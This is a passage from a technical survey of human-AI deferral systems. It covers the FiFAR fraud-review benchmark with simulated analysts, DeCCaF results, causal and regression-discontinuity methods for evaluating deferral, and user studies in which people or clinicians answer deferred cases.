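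4. Turn $z$ into two error probabilities, using $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$:

$$P(m=1\mid y=0,x)=\sigma(\beta_0-\alpha z),\qquad P(m=0\mid y=1,x)=\sigma(\beta_1+\alpha z)$$

The first is the chance of a false alarm, and the second is the chance of missing a fraud. The numbers $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ set the analyst's base error rates, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the features change them.

Suppose an analyst has weight $-1$ on the applicant's age, $-2$ on the alert score and $1$ on a third feature, with $\alpha=4$ and $\beta_0=\beta_1=-1$. The rescaled alert score is 0.1 and the third feature is at its median. Two applicants differ only in age:

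| Applicant | $z$ | Rejected if legitimate | Accepted if fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older than 90% of applicants | −0.24 | 50% | 12% |
| Younger than 90% of applicants | 0.08 | 21% | 34% |

This analyst is hard on older people, and a negative weight on the alert score also makes the analyst follow the model.

### Setting skill and bias

FiFAR has four groups of analysts. Standard analysts use the alert score and about twelve features, and on average they are as unfair to older customers as the model is. Unfair analysts wrongly reject older customers more often, model-agreeing analysts rely heavily on the alert score, and sparse analysts use fewer features. The groups have similar overall error rates, and some analysts do worse than the model.

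For the 2024 teams, Alves and colleagues gave each feature a 30% chance of receiving a random weight and set its weight to zero otherwise. They drew the weight on the alert score from a distribution centred on −2, the weight on age from one centred on −1, and $\alpha$ from one centred on 4.

They then drew a target cost for each analyst, centred on the classifier's cost with a spread of 20%. They capped it at 70% of the cost of rejecting every flagged application, because a worse analyst would hardly be worth employing. They picked a miss rate at random, which together with the target cost determines the false-alarm rate. Because each error rate rises steadily with its $\beta$, they could find the $\beta$ values that produce these rates by bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval containing the answer. In one scenario, the resulting team missed about 17% of frauds and rejected about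 28% of legitimate applications.

Alves and colleagues calibrated the simulated analysts to targets they chose, and they report no fit to real analysts' decisions. They cite studies showing that experts vary in skill, decide similar cases differently at different times and respond to a model's score. These studies support the general form of the simulation, but Alves and colleagues chose numbers such as −2 and 30% themselves.

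### Costs, workloads and one decision per case

Only 1.1% of the applications are fraudulent, so accuracy would be a poor measure. Alves and colleagues instead score each system by its cost, $\lambda\times\text{false alarms}+\text{missed frauds}$. They derive $\lambda$ from the alert model's threshold $t$, which they set so that the model wrongly flags 5% of legitimate applications. At that threshold the two mistakes should have equal expected cost, which gives $\lambda=t/(1-t)$. With $t=0.051$, $\lambda$ is 0.054, although the 2024 paper gives 0.057. A missed fraud then costs about as much as 18 false alarms. This ratio comes from the alert model rather than a bank's actual losses, so a different model would give a different ratio.

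Each analyst can also review only a limited number of applications per batch, which represents a period such as a working day. Without limits, a system could send every application to the best analyst. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) describes deferral systems that still favour a few experts on most cases.

For training, Alves and colleagues assume that a bank has run the alert model for several months and sent each alert to one randomly chosen analyst. The training data therefore has only one analyst's decision per case, but most loss functions for deferring to several experts require every expert's decision on each case. In testing, the simulation can supply the decision of whichever analyst a method picks.

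### The 300 test scenarios

The 2023 experiments varied the batch size (250 or 5,000 applications), the share of applications the analysts could review (20% or 50%), the share of analysts absent (none or half), whether analysts had equal workloads, and which groups were on the team. The results cover 32 combinations, and repeating them with different random seeds gave 300 scenarios.

In every scenario, the system rejects the applications with the highest alert scores, sends the next highest to analysts until they reach their limits, and accepts the rest. Alves and colleagues found no existing deferral method that could respect individual analysts' limits, so they compared three ways of assigning cases. Rejection learning assigns cases to analysts at random, so it is a version of selective prediction with a team. The other two use a model that predicts each analyst's chance of a false alarm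 or a missed fraud on each case. The greedy rule goes through the cases in order and gives each to the analyst with the lowest expected loss among those still below their limits. The batch rule finds the assignment with the lowest total expected loss for all cases together.

The two rules can assign cases differently. Suppose analyst A would be right on case 1 with probability 0.95 and on case 2 with 0.90, analyst B would be right with 0.90 and 0.60, and each can take one case. The greedy rule gives case 1 to A and case 2 to B, for an expected 1.55 right answers. Swapping the cases raises this to 1.80.

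The table shows the cost for batches of 5,000 with half of the applications open to review, no absences and equal workloads. The ranges are standard deviations. The alert model alone has a cost of 918.

| Team | Random assignment | Greedy rule | Batch rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 750 ± 11 | 776 ± 8 | 768 ± 1 |
| Standard | 731 ± 12 | 757 ± 2 | 777 ± 4 |
| Model-agreeing | 814 ± 12 | 905 ± 3 | 784 ± 3 |
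| Sparse | 764 ± 11 | 758 ± 4 | 737 ± 5 |
| Unfair | 712 ± 7 | 712 ± 3 | 682 ± 5 |

Adding analysts always lowered the cost, but in all 16 combinations with the mixed team, modelling analysts individually did worse than assigning cases at random. Alves and colleagues suggest that the training data had too few frauds for good estimates. The batch rule did best with the model-agreeing, sparse and unfair teams. They suggest that these analysts are easier to model because a dominant feature or a few simple ones determine their mistakes. If so, simple simulated experts favour methods that model the expert, which is a reason to doubt the leads those methods show with class-limited experts.

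Capacity also changed the ranking. When the mixed team could review half of the applications, the batch rule beat the greedy rule by 6 to 25 points if all analysts were present. If half of them were absent, the greedy rule matched or slightly beat the batch rule. With model-agreeing analysts, the batch rule performed about the same as random assignment when analysts could review 20% of applications, but was about 30 points ahead when they could review 50%.

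Under random assignment, having analysts review more applications reduced the cost only slightly. For the mixed team with batches of 250, no absences and varying workloads, the cost was 753 ± 12 when analysts reviewed 20% of applications and 746 ± 17 when they reviewed 50%.

The cost does not include this extra work or fairness, which Alves and colleagues measure separately. The unfair team had the lowest cost in the table, but with random assignment its false-alarm rate for one age group was five times the rate for the other, compared with about three times for the alert model alone.

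### DeCCaF and the changing cost of a false alarm

DeCCaF is essentially confidence comparison with several experts and limited workloads. A classifier estimates the chance of fraud. A second model uses the application and an analyst's identity to estimate the chance that this analyst would be right. A solver then assigns all cases in the batch to maximize the total estimated chance of a correct decision within the workload limits. During training, a legitimate application has weight $\lambda$ and a fraudulent one has weight 1, so both models focus on the more serious mistakes.

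Alves and colleagues argue against training the classifier jointly with the rejector. A jointly trained classifier is worst on the cases it expects to defer, and it has to answer those cases if analysts are absent. This is a practical objection to losses such as the realizable surrogate.

DeCCaF was tested in six scenarios, combining two alert rates with three values of $\lambda$. The alert model flagged either 5% or 15% of legitimate applications, and the values of $\lambda$ made a missed fraud cost as much as about 88, 18 or 3.5 false alarms. The main baseline was a one-vs-all system that has a separate model for each analyst and sends a case to the next-best analyst when the best one is at full capacity. The table gives the cost per 100 alerts, where a missed fraud costs 1, with 95% confidence intervals.

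| Legitimate applications flagged | $\lambda$ | Classifier alone | Random assignment | One-vs-all | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.84 ± 0.06 | 0.79 ± 0.04 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 ± 0.2 | 3.63 ± 0.07 | 3.4 ± 0.04 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 ± 0.2 | 11.13 ± 0.04 | 10.2 ± 0.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.07 | 0.87 ± 0.05 | 0.87 ± 0.02 | 0.74 ± 0.03 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 ± 0.1 | 3.55 ± 0.03 | 3.19 ± 0.03 |
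| 15% | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 ± 0.1 | 5.23 ± 0.08 | 4.85 ± 0.09 |

Alves and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 8.4%. DeCCaF has the lowest cost in every row, but its lead over random assignment in the first row is negligible. In that row, it beat random assignment in 56% of the test runs and the one-vs-all system in 52%, which is no better than chance. The one-vs-all system clearly beats random assignment when the cost of false alarms is high ($\lambda=0.285$), but it is level with it or slightly worse when that cost is lowest.

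At $\lambda=0.0114$, the models of the analysts were worse than random guessing at ranking cases by how likely the analyst was to be right. Alves and colleagues note that a system can still gain in this setting by choosing well which cases go to the classifier.

The DeCCaF paper attributes the method's lead to modelling the whole team together, but the one-vs-all system differs from DeCCaF in two ways. It uses separate models, and it assigns cases greedily instead of with a solver. Its models ranked the analysts' chances of a correct decision about as well as DeCCaF's did, so part of the lead may come from the solver. Giving both systems the same solver would separate the two effects.

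The experiment also fixes how many alerts the classifier handles. Alves and colleagues gave each of the nine analysts and the classifier about a tenth of the alerts, with some variation between tests. The results therefore show how well a system divides work within a team, but give little evidence about how much of the work it should leave to people.

### What the simulated analysts leave out

In this formula, the chance of a mistake depends on the application, but not quite on its difficulty. A higher $z$ lowers the chance of a false alarm and raises the chance of a missed fraud. For every application, being fraudulent rather than legitimate multiplies the odds that the analyst rejects it by the same factor, $e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1)}$, which is 7.4 for both the older and the younger applicant in the earlier example. The features therefore change how readily the analyst rejects an application,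 but not how well the analyst can tell fraudulent applications from legitimate ones. The model has no separate way to represent a forged application that would fool almost anyone. Alves and colleagues justified their approach by saying that people do worse on hard cases, and the formula captures only part of that.

They also acknowledge that increasing a feature's value can only raise or only lower the chance of an error, whereas a real analyst might be suspicious of both very low and very high incomes. This restriction may exaggerate bias against a group.

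Calibration also sets in advance how good the team is relative to the classifier. In the second row of the DeCCaF table, the classifier alone cost 4.58 and rejecting every alert cost 4.79, so the cap on an analyst's target cost would be about 3.35, or 27% below the classifier's cost. If the costs were in similar proportion when Alves and colleagues created the team, about nine in ten analysts would have hit the cap. Most of the team would then have had the same overall skill and outperformed the classifier, so part of the gain from using people comes from the calibration rule.

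The confidence intervals don't cover how the results might change with different analysts. Alves and colleagues ran 25 tests per scenario, combining five random divisions of the training alerts with five sets of workloads, but they used only one team in each scenario. The teams in all six scenarios also have the same feature weights.

The formula has no term for workload either, although *No Need for Learning to Defer?* gives fatigue as a main reason for limiting work.

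Feedzai calls the application datasets synthetic, and Alves and colleagues say they came from a data generator applied to anonymised records of real account applications. Generated data can preserve broad patterns, such as the rarity of fraud, but lose unusual combinations of details that an analyst would notice. FiFAR is therefore best suited to checking whether a method respects workload limits or fails when analysts are absent. An 8% gain on FiFAR is weak evidence of how large the gain would be in a bank.

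### Are there real data to use instead?

Alves and colleagues agree that researchers should prefer real decisions where they exist. Their reply to the objections is that almost none do in a usable form. To train and test a system that chooses among several experts, a dataset needs many decisions from each identified person, and every person's answer on every test case. In 2023 they knew of only two real public datasets suitable for such systems:

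| Dataset | Cases | People | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays | 4,374 | 22 | few images |
| Tweets, relabelled | 1,471 | 170 | about 87 labels per person |

A separate team of three radiologists determined the correct answers for the X-rays, so the 22 readers' own votes don't inflate their scores.

Work from 2026 suggests that the gap remains. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reuses data from earlier experiments on human decisions. In one, 98 people judged the same 50 beer reviews, so the answers are complete but cover very few cases. In another, 80 people judged 320 hotel reviews, with five people per review, so each person judged about 20. Neither dataset has enough decisions per person to learn anyone's habits in detail.

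BenchCouncil offers a larger collection of 7,500 diagnosis records from 14 medical centres, showing how clinicians work with AI models. Its size makes it useful for studying how AI advice affects doctors. A deferral benchmark would also need several identified clinicians to decide the same cases, which can't be inferred from the number of records and centres.

Researchers are still building simulations. *HCCD-DS v2* (Kesgin, 2026) simulates users with different levels of expertise who accept or override an AI system's recommendations in healthcare, cybersecurity and networks of connected devices. *PixSim* (2026) simulates fraud in Brazil's instant-payment system, with limits on analysts' capacity. It uses the central bank's monthly statistics, which can tie the simulated payments and disputes to real totals but don't record how individual analysts decide cases.

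Some methods reduce the number of expert labels needed for training. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) proposes algorithms that choose which experts to ask about each training case, because asking every expert about every case is expensive. DeCCaF needs only one expert's decision per training case. Testing either method on historical records is still a problem, because if analyst A reviewed an application that the new system would have sent to analyst B, the record doesn't contain B's answer.

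## Estimating the effect of deferral when only one decision is recorded

A log of past decisions shows how the person who handled a case answered it, but not how anyone else would have. Medical researchers face the same problem, because a patient either takes a drug or doesn't. Statisticians handle it by defining two potential outcomes for each patient, one with the drug and one without, and working out how much of the difference they can estimate from the data. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana, Álvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) applies this approach to deferral.

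The treatment here is deferral to the human. For case $i$, $T_i(0)$ is 1 if the classifier would answer correctly and 0 if it wouldn't, and $T_i(1)$ is the same for the human. The effect of deferring the case is $T_i(1)-T_i(0)$, which is 1 when only the human would be right, −1 when only the classifier would be right, and 0 when both would be right or both wrong.

The available answers determine what an evaluator can compute. A company that moderates posts can run its own classifier on the posts it deferred, so it has both answers for each. An outside auditor may see only the human's answers on those posts. In a hospital where doctors used to read every image and a classifier now reads some of them, nobody has the doctor's answer on the images the classifier reads.

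### When both answers exist for the deferred cases

Suppose the system defers $n_1$ of $n$ cases. The classifier answers the kept cases whether or not there is a human, so they cancel when we subtract the classifier's accuracy on all cases from the system accuracy:

$$A_{\text{system}}-A_{\text{classifier}}=\frac1n\sum_{i\ \text{deferred}}\big(T_i(1)-T_i(0)\big)=\frac{n_1}{n}\,\tau .$$

Here $\tau$ is the average effect of deferral on the deferred cases, which is the human's advantage over the classifier there. In the earlier example with 1,000 X-rays, the system defers 40% of them, and the human is right on 88% of these while the classifier would be right on 70%. The advantage is 18 points, so the gain over all cases is $0.4\times18=7.2$ points.

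The 18-point advantage is a net figure. For example, the human might correct 95 of the classifier's mistakes and replace 23 of its right answers with wrong ones, for a net gain of 72 of the 400 cases. The standard error of the advantage would then be about 2.6 points. If both counts were higher, the advantage could stay the same but have a larger standard error.

Palomba and colleagues stress that the gain in system accuracy, which most papers report, is not the effect of deferring a case, and note that dividing the gain by the deferred share gives that effect. Anyone who knows the coverage, the system accuracy and the same classifier's accuracy on all cases can therefore compute $\tau$ from a published table, so the causal framework extracts nothing new from the data when both answers are available. It does separate the share of cases the human handles from the average gain in accuracy on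 those cases. On the tweets, for example, the system trained with $L_{RS}$ was 3.0 points more accurate than its classifier when it deferred about 10% of cases, and the annotator's advantage on those cases was 29.5 points. Deferring about 30% raised the gain to 5.2 points but lowered the advantage to 17.2.

The estimated effect of deferral can mislead because it compares the human with the system's own classifier, which may be poor. On the chest X-rays, the classifier trained with the asymmetric softmax loss of Cao and colleagues was right only 51.2% of the time on its own. At a target coverage of 90%, the radiologist was 88.7 points more accurate than this classifier on the deferred cases, the largest effect on any dataset as a whole. Yet the system's accuracy was only 63.2%, while leaving every X-ray to the radiologist would have given 87.1%. It is better to compare the human with the best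 classifier the hospital could have trained without deferral. The other methods, apart from differentiable triage, produced classifiers that, on their own, were right on 83% to 85% of the X-rays.

### Effects on five datasets

Palomba and colleagues trained the asymmetric softmax and six of the seven methods from the 2023 benchmark (all but the mixture of experts) on synthetic data with a simulated expert and on four human-labelled datasets: CIFAR-10H, the hate-speech tweets, chest X-rays labelled for airspace opacity, and Galaxy Zoo. They split each dataset once into training, validation and test cases, and set the thresholds on the validation cases to reach coverages from 10% to 90%.

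For each dataset, the table shows the method they singled out as most accurate, at the coverage where its system accuracy was highest. The figures are percentages, except in the last column, which is in percentage points.

| Dataset | Test cases | Method | Classifier alone | Human alone | System accuracy | Target coverage | Human's advantage on deferred cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points | 10,000 | Asymmetric softmax | 68.9 | 77.2 | 90.0 | 40 | 35.3 |
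| CIFAR-10H | 2,000 | Confidence comparison | 93.9 | 95.8 | 97.8 | 80 | 20.0 |
| Tweets | about 5,000 | $L_{RS}$ | 87.8 | 90.8 | 93.0 | 70 | 17.2 |
| X-rays | about 880 | $L_{RS}$ | 83.2 | 87.1 | 90.2 | 40 | 12.3 |
| Galaxy Zoo | 2,000 | Confidence comparison | 84.3 | 74.3 | 85.6 | 80 | 6.8 |

Palomba and colleagues ran 665 hypothesis tests, so they called an effect significant only if its p-value was below 0.05/665, or about 0.000075. All the advantages in the table meet this threshold except the one on Galaxy Zoo. The 95% intervals, calculated back from the p-values, are roughly 15 to 25 points on CIFAR-10H, 14 to 20 on the tweets and 8 to 16 on the X-rays. These intervals don't include the variation from retraining, and choosing the best method and coverage on the test cases makes the figures slightly optimistic.

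Palomba and colleagues write that every estimate on the first four datasets differs significantly from zero, but some estimates don't meet the paper's own significance threshold. For example, when $L_{RS}$ deferred all the X-rays, the radiologist's advantage was 3.9 points, with a p-value of 0.018.

The effect on the tweets is also doubtful because the annotator's own vote helped set the correct label, which inflates the annotator's measured accuracy. On tweets that people label no better than chance, this inflation alone is 25 points, more than the 17.2 in the table, and a rejector tends to select exactly such tweets.

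The choice of method made little difference on the four human-labelled datasets. With each method at its best coverage, selective prediction came within 0.5 points of the most accurate method on all of them, but it was 7.5 points behind on the artificial data. The 2023 benchmark showed the same pattern. Handing some cases to a person clearly helped on CIFAR-10H and the X-rays, but these results give little reason to prefer one of the leading losses for deciding which cases to hand over.

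Differentiable triage did much worse. On CIFAR-10H at 90% coverage, its advantage was −0.5 points (p = 0.317), which is what a single disagreement would produce. It apparently deferred about 200 images, and the human and the classifier were both right or both wrong on all but one of them.

Palomba and colleagues also computed the effect separately for men and women on the X-rays. With $L_{RS}$ at 80% coverage, the radiologist's advantage was 26.2 points for men and 14.5 points for women. Only the first passed the threshold, and they conclude that deferral benefits male patients but not female ones. The data don't support this, because the difference between the two groups is 11.7 points with a standard error of about 7 and could easily be chance. At 40% coverage the gap was smaller, with advantages of 13.7 points for men and 10.6 for women. The method can detect unequal effects between groups,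 but doing so requires testing the difference itself.

### Galaxy Zoo, where the classifier beat the volunteers

The version of Galaxy Zoo used here has 10,000 images of galaxies, each labelled smooth or not smooth by thirty volunteers. The majority answer counts as correct, and one of the thirty, drawn at random, serves as the expert. With so many votes, the expert's score is inflated much less than it is for the tweets.

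A single volunteer agreed with the majority label on 74.3% of the test images, while a pretrained image network fine-tuned on the majority labels agreed on about 84%. The network had learned to predict the majority label, and an individual's vote is a noisy version of that label.

Deferring many images reduced the system's accuracy. With confidence comparison, the human's advantage was −10.0 points when the system deferred everything and −6.7 points at 30% coverage, and both differences are significant at the strict threshold. The advantage became positive only once coverage reached 70%. At 80% and 90% coverage it was 6.8 and 9.6 points, with p-values of 0.047 and 0.036, so neither is significant after the correction. These advantages raised system accuracy by 1.3 and 1.0 points, or about 26 and 20 galaxies out of 2,000. Differentiable triage had a negative effect at every coverage.

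Palomba and colleagues conclude that a deferring system would not improve on full automation here. A safer reading is that the test was inconclusive. At 90% coverage the system defers about 200 images, and the human's advantage must be about 18 points to pass the corrected threshold. The gain is small at best, but the results are compatible with a human advantage of five or ten points on the hardest galaxies.

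### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

An auditor who has only the human's answers on the deferred cases cannot compute $\tau$. Palomba and colleagues use regression discontinuity, a design that education researchers introduced in 1960. It applies whenever a score decides who gets a treatment. A deferring system scores each case by estimating how much better the human would do than the classifier, and it defers every case whose score reaches the threshold.

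Suppose a hospital defers images with a score of at least 0.6 to a doctor. The classifier is right on 84% of images just below 0.6, and the doctor is right on 87% of images just above it. Images with scores of 0.59 and 0.61 should be about equally hard, so the 3-point jump estimates the doctor's advantage on images at the threshold. In practice, few images are that close, so the usual procedure fits a line to the results on each side, giving nearby cases more weight, and measures the gap between the two lines at the threshold.

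The design relies on a continuity assumption. Let $K$ be the score and $\kappa$ the threshold. The classifier's expected accuracy $\mathbb{E}[T(0)\mid K=k]$ and the human's expected accuracy $\mathbb{E}[T(1)\mid K=k]$ must not jump at $k=\kappa$. Both can rise or fall with the score, as long as they do so smoothly there. Then

$$\tau_{RD}=\mathbb{E}[T(1)-T(0)\mid K=\kappa]$$

equals the jump in the system's accuracy at the threshold.

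This quantity applies only at the threshold of 0.6 because the auditor does not observe both accuracies at any other score. At a score of 0.9, the auditor knows how often the doctor is right but has no nearby case that the classifier answered. The doctor's advantage there could be zero or 30 points without changing the jump at 0.6.

$\tau_{RD}$ can therefore be small even when deferral is useful. If the hospital moves the threshold so that one more case in a hundred goes to the doctor, system accuracy changes by $\tau_{RD}/100$. At the threshold that gives the highest accuracy, $\tau_{RD}$ should be zero, however much the deferred cases benefit as a group. A positive value is a reason to defer more and a negative value is a reason to defer less, so the design is better suited to tuning a threshold than to judging the system as a whole.

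The estimates on the artificial data followed this pattern. For the asymmetric softmax system, $\tau_{RD}$ was −35.6 points at 20% coverage and 48.5 points at 60%, both highly significant. It changed sign between 40% and 50% coverage, where system accuracy peaked.

The human-labelled data gave much weaker results. Across CIFAR-10H, the tweets and the X-rays, only 3 of 187 estimates passed the corrected significance threshold. One estimate on CIFAR-10H put the human 84 points behind the classifier, with a p-value of 0.095, although the two differ by only about 3 points overall. The test sets have too few cases near any deferral threshold.

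One of the three is the 34.8 points for $L_{RS}$ on the tweets at 90% coverage. The dataset contains both answers, so the accuracy curve provides a rough check. System accuracy fell from 92.3% at 80% coverage to 90.8% at 90%, so the annotator's advantage was about 15 points on the tweets deferred at 80% but not at 90%. It averaged 29.5 points on the tweets still deferred at 90%. The true value at the threshold is probably between those two figures. The regression estimate is consistent with that but very imprecise, with an interval of about 18 to 51 points.

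### Checking the continuity assumption

Nobody can verify the continuity assumption directly, because it concerns answers that don't exist. Palomba and colleagues ran three tests that could expose a violation. They looked for jumps at false thresholds, where the same party answers on both sides. They replaced the real outcome with coin tosses, which should show no jump. They also checked whether the number of cases changes abruptly at the real threshold.

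The tweets passed all three tests. The artificial points and the X-rays failed the third at some coverages. Galaxy Zoo failed the first and, at most coverages, the third, because its reject scores cluster around a single value and accuracy changes sharply with tiny changes in score. The regression estimates for confidence comparison on Galaxy Zoo were between −15 and −23 points at coverages from 10% to 60%. The volunteers were less accurate than the model, but the estimates appear to overstate the gap. At 60% coverage the estimate is −22.8, while the accuracy curve implies a value between about −17 and −7.

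The choice of score also needs care when a hospital scores the same patient repeatedly. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) discusses hospital alerts that go off when a risk score based on vital signs crosses a threshold. A patient's highest score correctly shows whether an alert ever went off, but an alert changes the patient's care, so a highest score recorded after one may already reflect the treatment. This problem affects systems that monitor patients and repeatedly decide whether to call a doctor, but not those that score an X-ray once.

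### Collecting the missing answers

An earlier method, from *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023), treats the predictions that a classifier withholds as missing data and estimates how accurate the classifier would have been if it had answered everything. The method requires the classifier to abstain with some probability instead of by a fixed rule. Palomba and colleagues object that it is impractical or unethical to defer cases to a human at random.

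That objection has less force when a small random sample would go to a second reader. The hospital's doctors could also read a random 5% of the images that the classifier keeps, without changing who decides. Each reading would represent twenty images, so the hospital could estimate the doctors' accuracy on all kept cases instead of only near the threshold. Storing the classifier's answer on deferred cases is easier still, and it turns the harder problem into the easy one because both answers are then known for those cases. Only 3 of 187 estimates were significant without both answers, while the effects were clear with them, which suggests that storing the classifier's answer is very useful.

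Either approach also needs the correct answer for each case it uses, which the benchmarks provide for every test case. In a hospital, the correct reading of an X-ray may become known only if someone orders further tests, which is less likely when the first reader calls the image normal. If doctors' readings lead to more tests than the classifier's do, a larger share of the doctors' mistakes will appear in the records.

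### What the recorded answers leave out

Like the other benchmarks built on recorded labels, these estimates assume that people would give the same answer if the system deferred the case to them. Palomba and colleagues acknowledge that an expert might put extra effort into deferred cases, which they count as a possible violation of continuity.

In a live system, deferral may change how much effort a person makes, but this matters less for the jump at the threshold than has been suggested. Every human answer above the threshold is to a deferred case, so the jump already includes any change in effort. Nobody can separate that change from the person's ordinary skill, but a hospital deciding whether to defer cases at the threshold may not need to. Benchmark labels do not include the effect of being asked, and no statistical adjustment can restore it.

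*Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani et al., 2026) applies potential outcomes to the person's answer instead of assuming it is fixed. It studies when to show someone extra information, such as a model's prediction, so the two potential outcomes are the person's decisions with and without that information. Because a person can see a case for the first time only once, the study gives each case to at least two people, one under each condition, and estimates the effect for an average member of the group. The same design would work for deferral, with some people reading a case in their ordinary work and others receiving it from the rejector.

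Their method still assumes that a person's decision depends only on what that person sees in the case at hand. Palomba and colleagues likewise assume that deferring one case doesn't affect the outcome of another. Pesenti and colleagues tested this kind of assumption on Galaxy Zoo images in August 2026. They showed 226 people 150 galaxies each, drawn from images that an $L_{RS}$ system had deferred. Participants correctly classified 62% of the smooth galaxies when 90% of the galaxies they saw were smooth, 72% when half were, and 79% when 10% were. The images came from the same pool each time, so the difference came from the mix of galaxies participants saw. Moving a threshold changes that mix, so it can also change the human's accuracy on a given case.

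## Experiments in which people answer the deferred cases

Recorded labels cannot show whether people answer differently when a model defers a case to them. A few research groups have tested this by having people answer deferred cases.

### Telling people that the model deferred

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) uses photographs from camera traps (motion-triggered cameras) in the Serengeti. The task is to decide whether each one shows an animal. A group of image networks gives each photograph a score between 0 and 1, and the system defers when the score falls inside a chosen interval. The system therefore uses a confidence threshold rather than a surrogate loss. The researchers used volunteers' recorded labels to choose an interval that defers about 1% of photographs. In those records, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the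 time and the model 97.2%.

They then recruited 198 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person labelled 80 deferred photographs, 20 in each of four conditions. The screen showed the model's prediction, the fact that the model had deferred, both, or neither. The model had misclassified half of the photographs. The table gives the participants' accuracy, with the bottom row calculated from averages in the paper.

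| | Deferral not shown | Deferral shown |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction not shown | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| Prediction shown | about 56.5% | about 59% |

Telling people that the model had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 points when its prediction was hidden. The test statistic implies a 95% interval of about 1.7 to 5.3 points. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy by an average of 2.4 points across the deferral conditions, with an interval of about 0.8 to 4.0.

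Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrate harder when they infer that a photograph is difficult. They did not record how long people took, so this is untested. Seeing only the prediction reduced accuracy overall because, compared with no message, it lowered accuracy by 8.7 points when the model was wrong and raised it by only 5.1 points when the model was right. The experiment used equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, which exaggerates the net harm. The model was right on 57.7% of all the photographs the system deferred, and with that mix the net loss would shrink from 1.8 points to about 0.7.

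The participants were far less accurate than the recorded 96.1%, but this gap does not measure how deferral changes a person's accuracy, because the 96.1% comes from other people labeling a set of mostly non-deferred cases. Benchmarks that use a recorded label for each deferred case already account for some of the extra difficulty of those cases. On CIFAR-10H, for example, people did worse on the deferred images. Applying a person's average accuracy to the deferred cases would leave out this difficulty.

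The deferral message also has little effect on the whole system's accuracy when 1% of photographs are deferred, because a 3.5-point gain in human accuracy then adds 0.035 points, or three to four photographs in 10,000. The system's main benefit is saving time. People would check about 1,000 photographs a month instead of 109,000, which Bondi and colleagues estimate would take 3 hours instead of 302.

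### Sending people the images that suit them

Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, used a rejector that models the person. They trained a confidence comparison system on the distorted photographs of ImageNet-16H at noise level 110, using one recorded answer per photograph. The 2023 benchmark also includes this task.

The 196 participants, also from Prolific, each classified 20 photographs. One group knew that an AI model was passing photographs on to them. A second group received photographs from the same deferred set but was not told about the model. The third group worked alone on photographs drawn at random from the whole test set. The figures in brackets are standard deviations across participants.

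| | Knew about the deferral | Did not know | Worked alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.5% (11.2) | 83.7% (12.3) | 67.1% (13.1) |
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.65 (0.66) | 3.62 (0.73) | 3.35 (0.70) |
| Confidence in own ability, from 1 to 7 | 5.29 (0.96) | 5.37 (1.05) | 4.63 (1.25) |

After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, both deferral groups scored about 17 points higher than the group that worked alone, with 95% intervals of roughly 13 to 21 points. Most of this gap comes from which photographs were deferred. The rejector deferred the ones it predicted people would get right, and the model was right on only 60% of those. The deferred photographs were easier for people than the average photograph, unlike in the camera-trap study.

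Comparing the two deferral groups isolates the effect of knowing about the deferral. The difference was 0.8 points, and Hemmer and colleagues conclude that knowing neither helps nor harms. If the groups were of equal size, the 95% interval runs from about −3 to +5 points, which rules out a large effect but not one of 3.5 points, the size Bondi and colleagues found. The two studies also used different tasks and messages, so their results don't conflict.

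Satisfaction rose by about 0.3 on the five-point scale in both deferral groups, with an interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.6 for the informed group. Hemmer and colleagues attribute the gains in accuracy and satisfaction partly to greater confidence. But they measured confidence after the 20 photographs, so people may have felt more confident because the photographs were easier for them.

The model and informed participants together were right on 80.0% of photographs, compared with 75.8% for the model alone. Dividing this 4.2-point gain by the participants' 24.5-point advantage over the model on deferred photographs implies that the system deferred about 17% of the test photographs. The 2023 benchmark, which used recorded answers, reported 79.2% for confidence comparison at this noise level. The live result is close to that, but the networks and data splits differed, so the agreement could be partly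 luck.

### Clinicians who learn that the model defers

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 clinicians from nine US states read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Its causes include pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and one patient can have several. The clinicians decided separately on antibiotics, diuretics and steroids for each patient.

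Each clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The screen showed 125 clinicians all the model's predictions. For the other 134, the system withheld the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed the message that the model "defers to you". Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to decide what to withhold, so this was a nearly ideal filter rather than a learned rejector. Clinicians also made the final decision in every case, whereas under learning to defer the classifier answers the cases it keeps.

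The table covers only the decisions the filter would withhold. The figures are percentages with 95% intervals.

| | No AI | All predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62 (47–75) | 50 (36–65) | 55 (40–69) |
| Needed treatments not given | 31 (22–42) | 41 (31–53) | 42 (31–53) |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40 (18–67) | 55 (28–79) | 41 (19–68) |

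Answers collected without AI would put the clinicians' accuracy on the deferred cases at 62%. Their actual accuracy was 55%, which was not a statistically significant difference, but missed treatments rose significantly, from 31% to 42%. System accuracy would hide this rise because it counts missed and unnecessary treatments equally, although Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreating these patients may do more harm than overtreating them.

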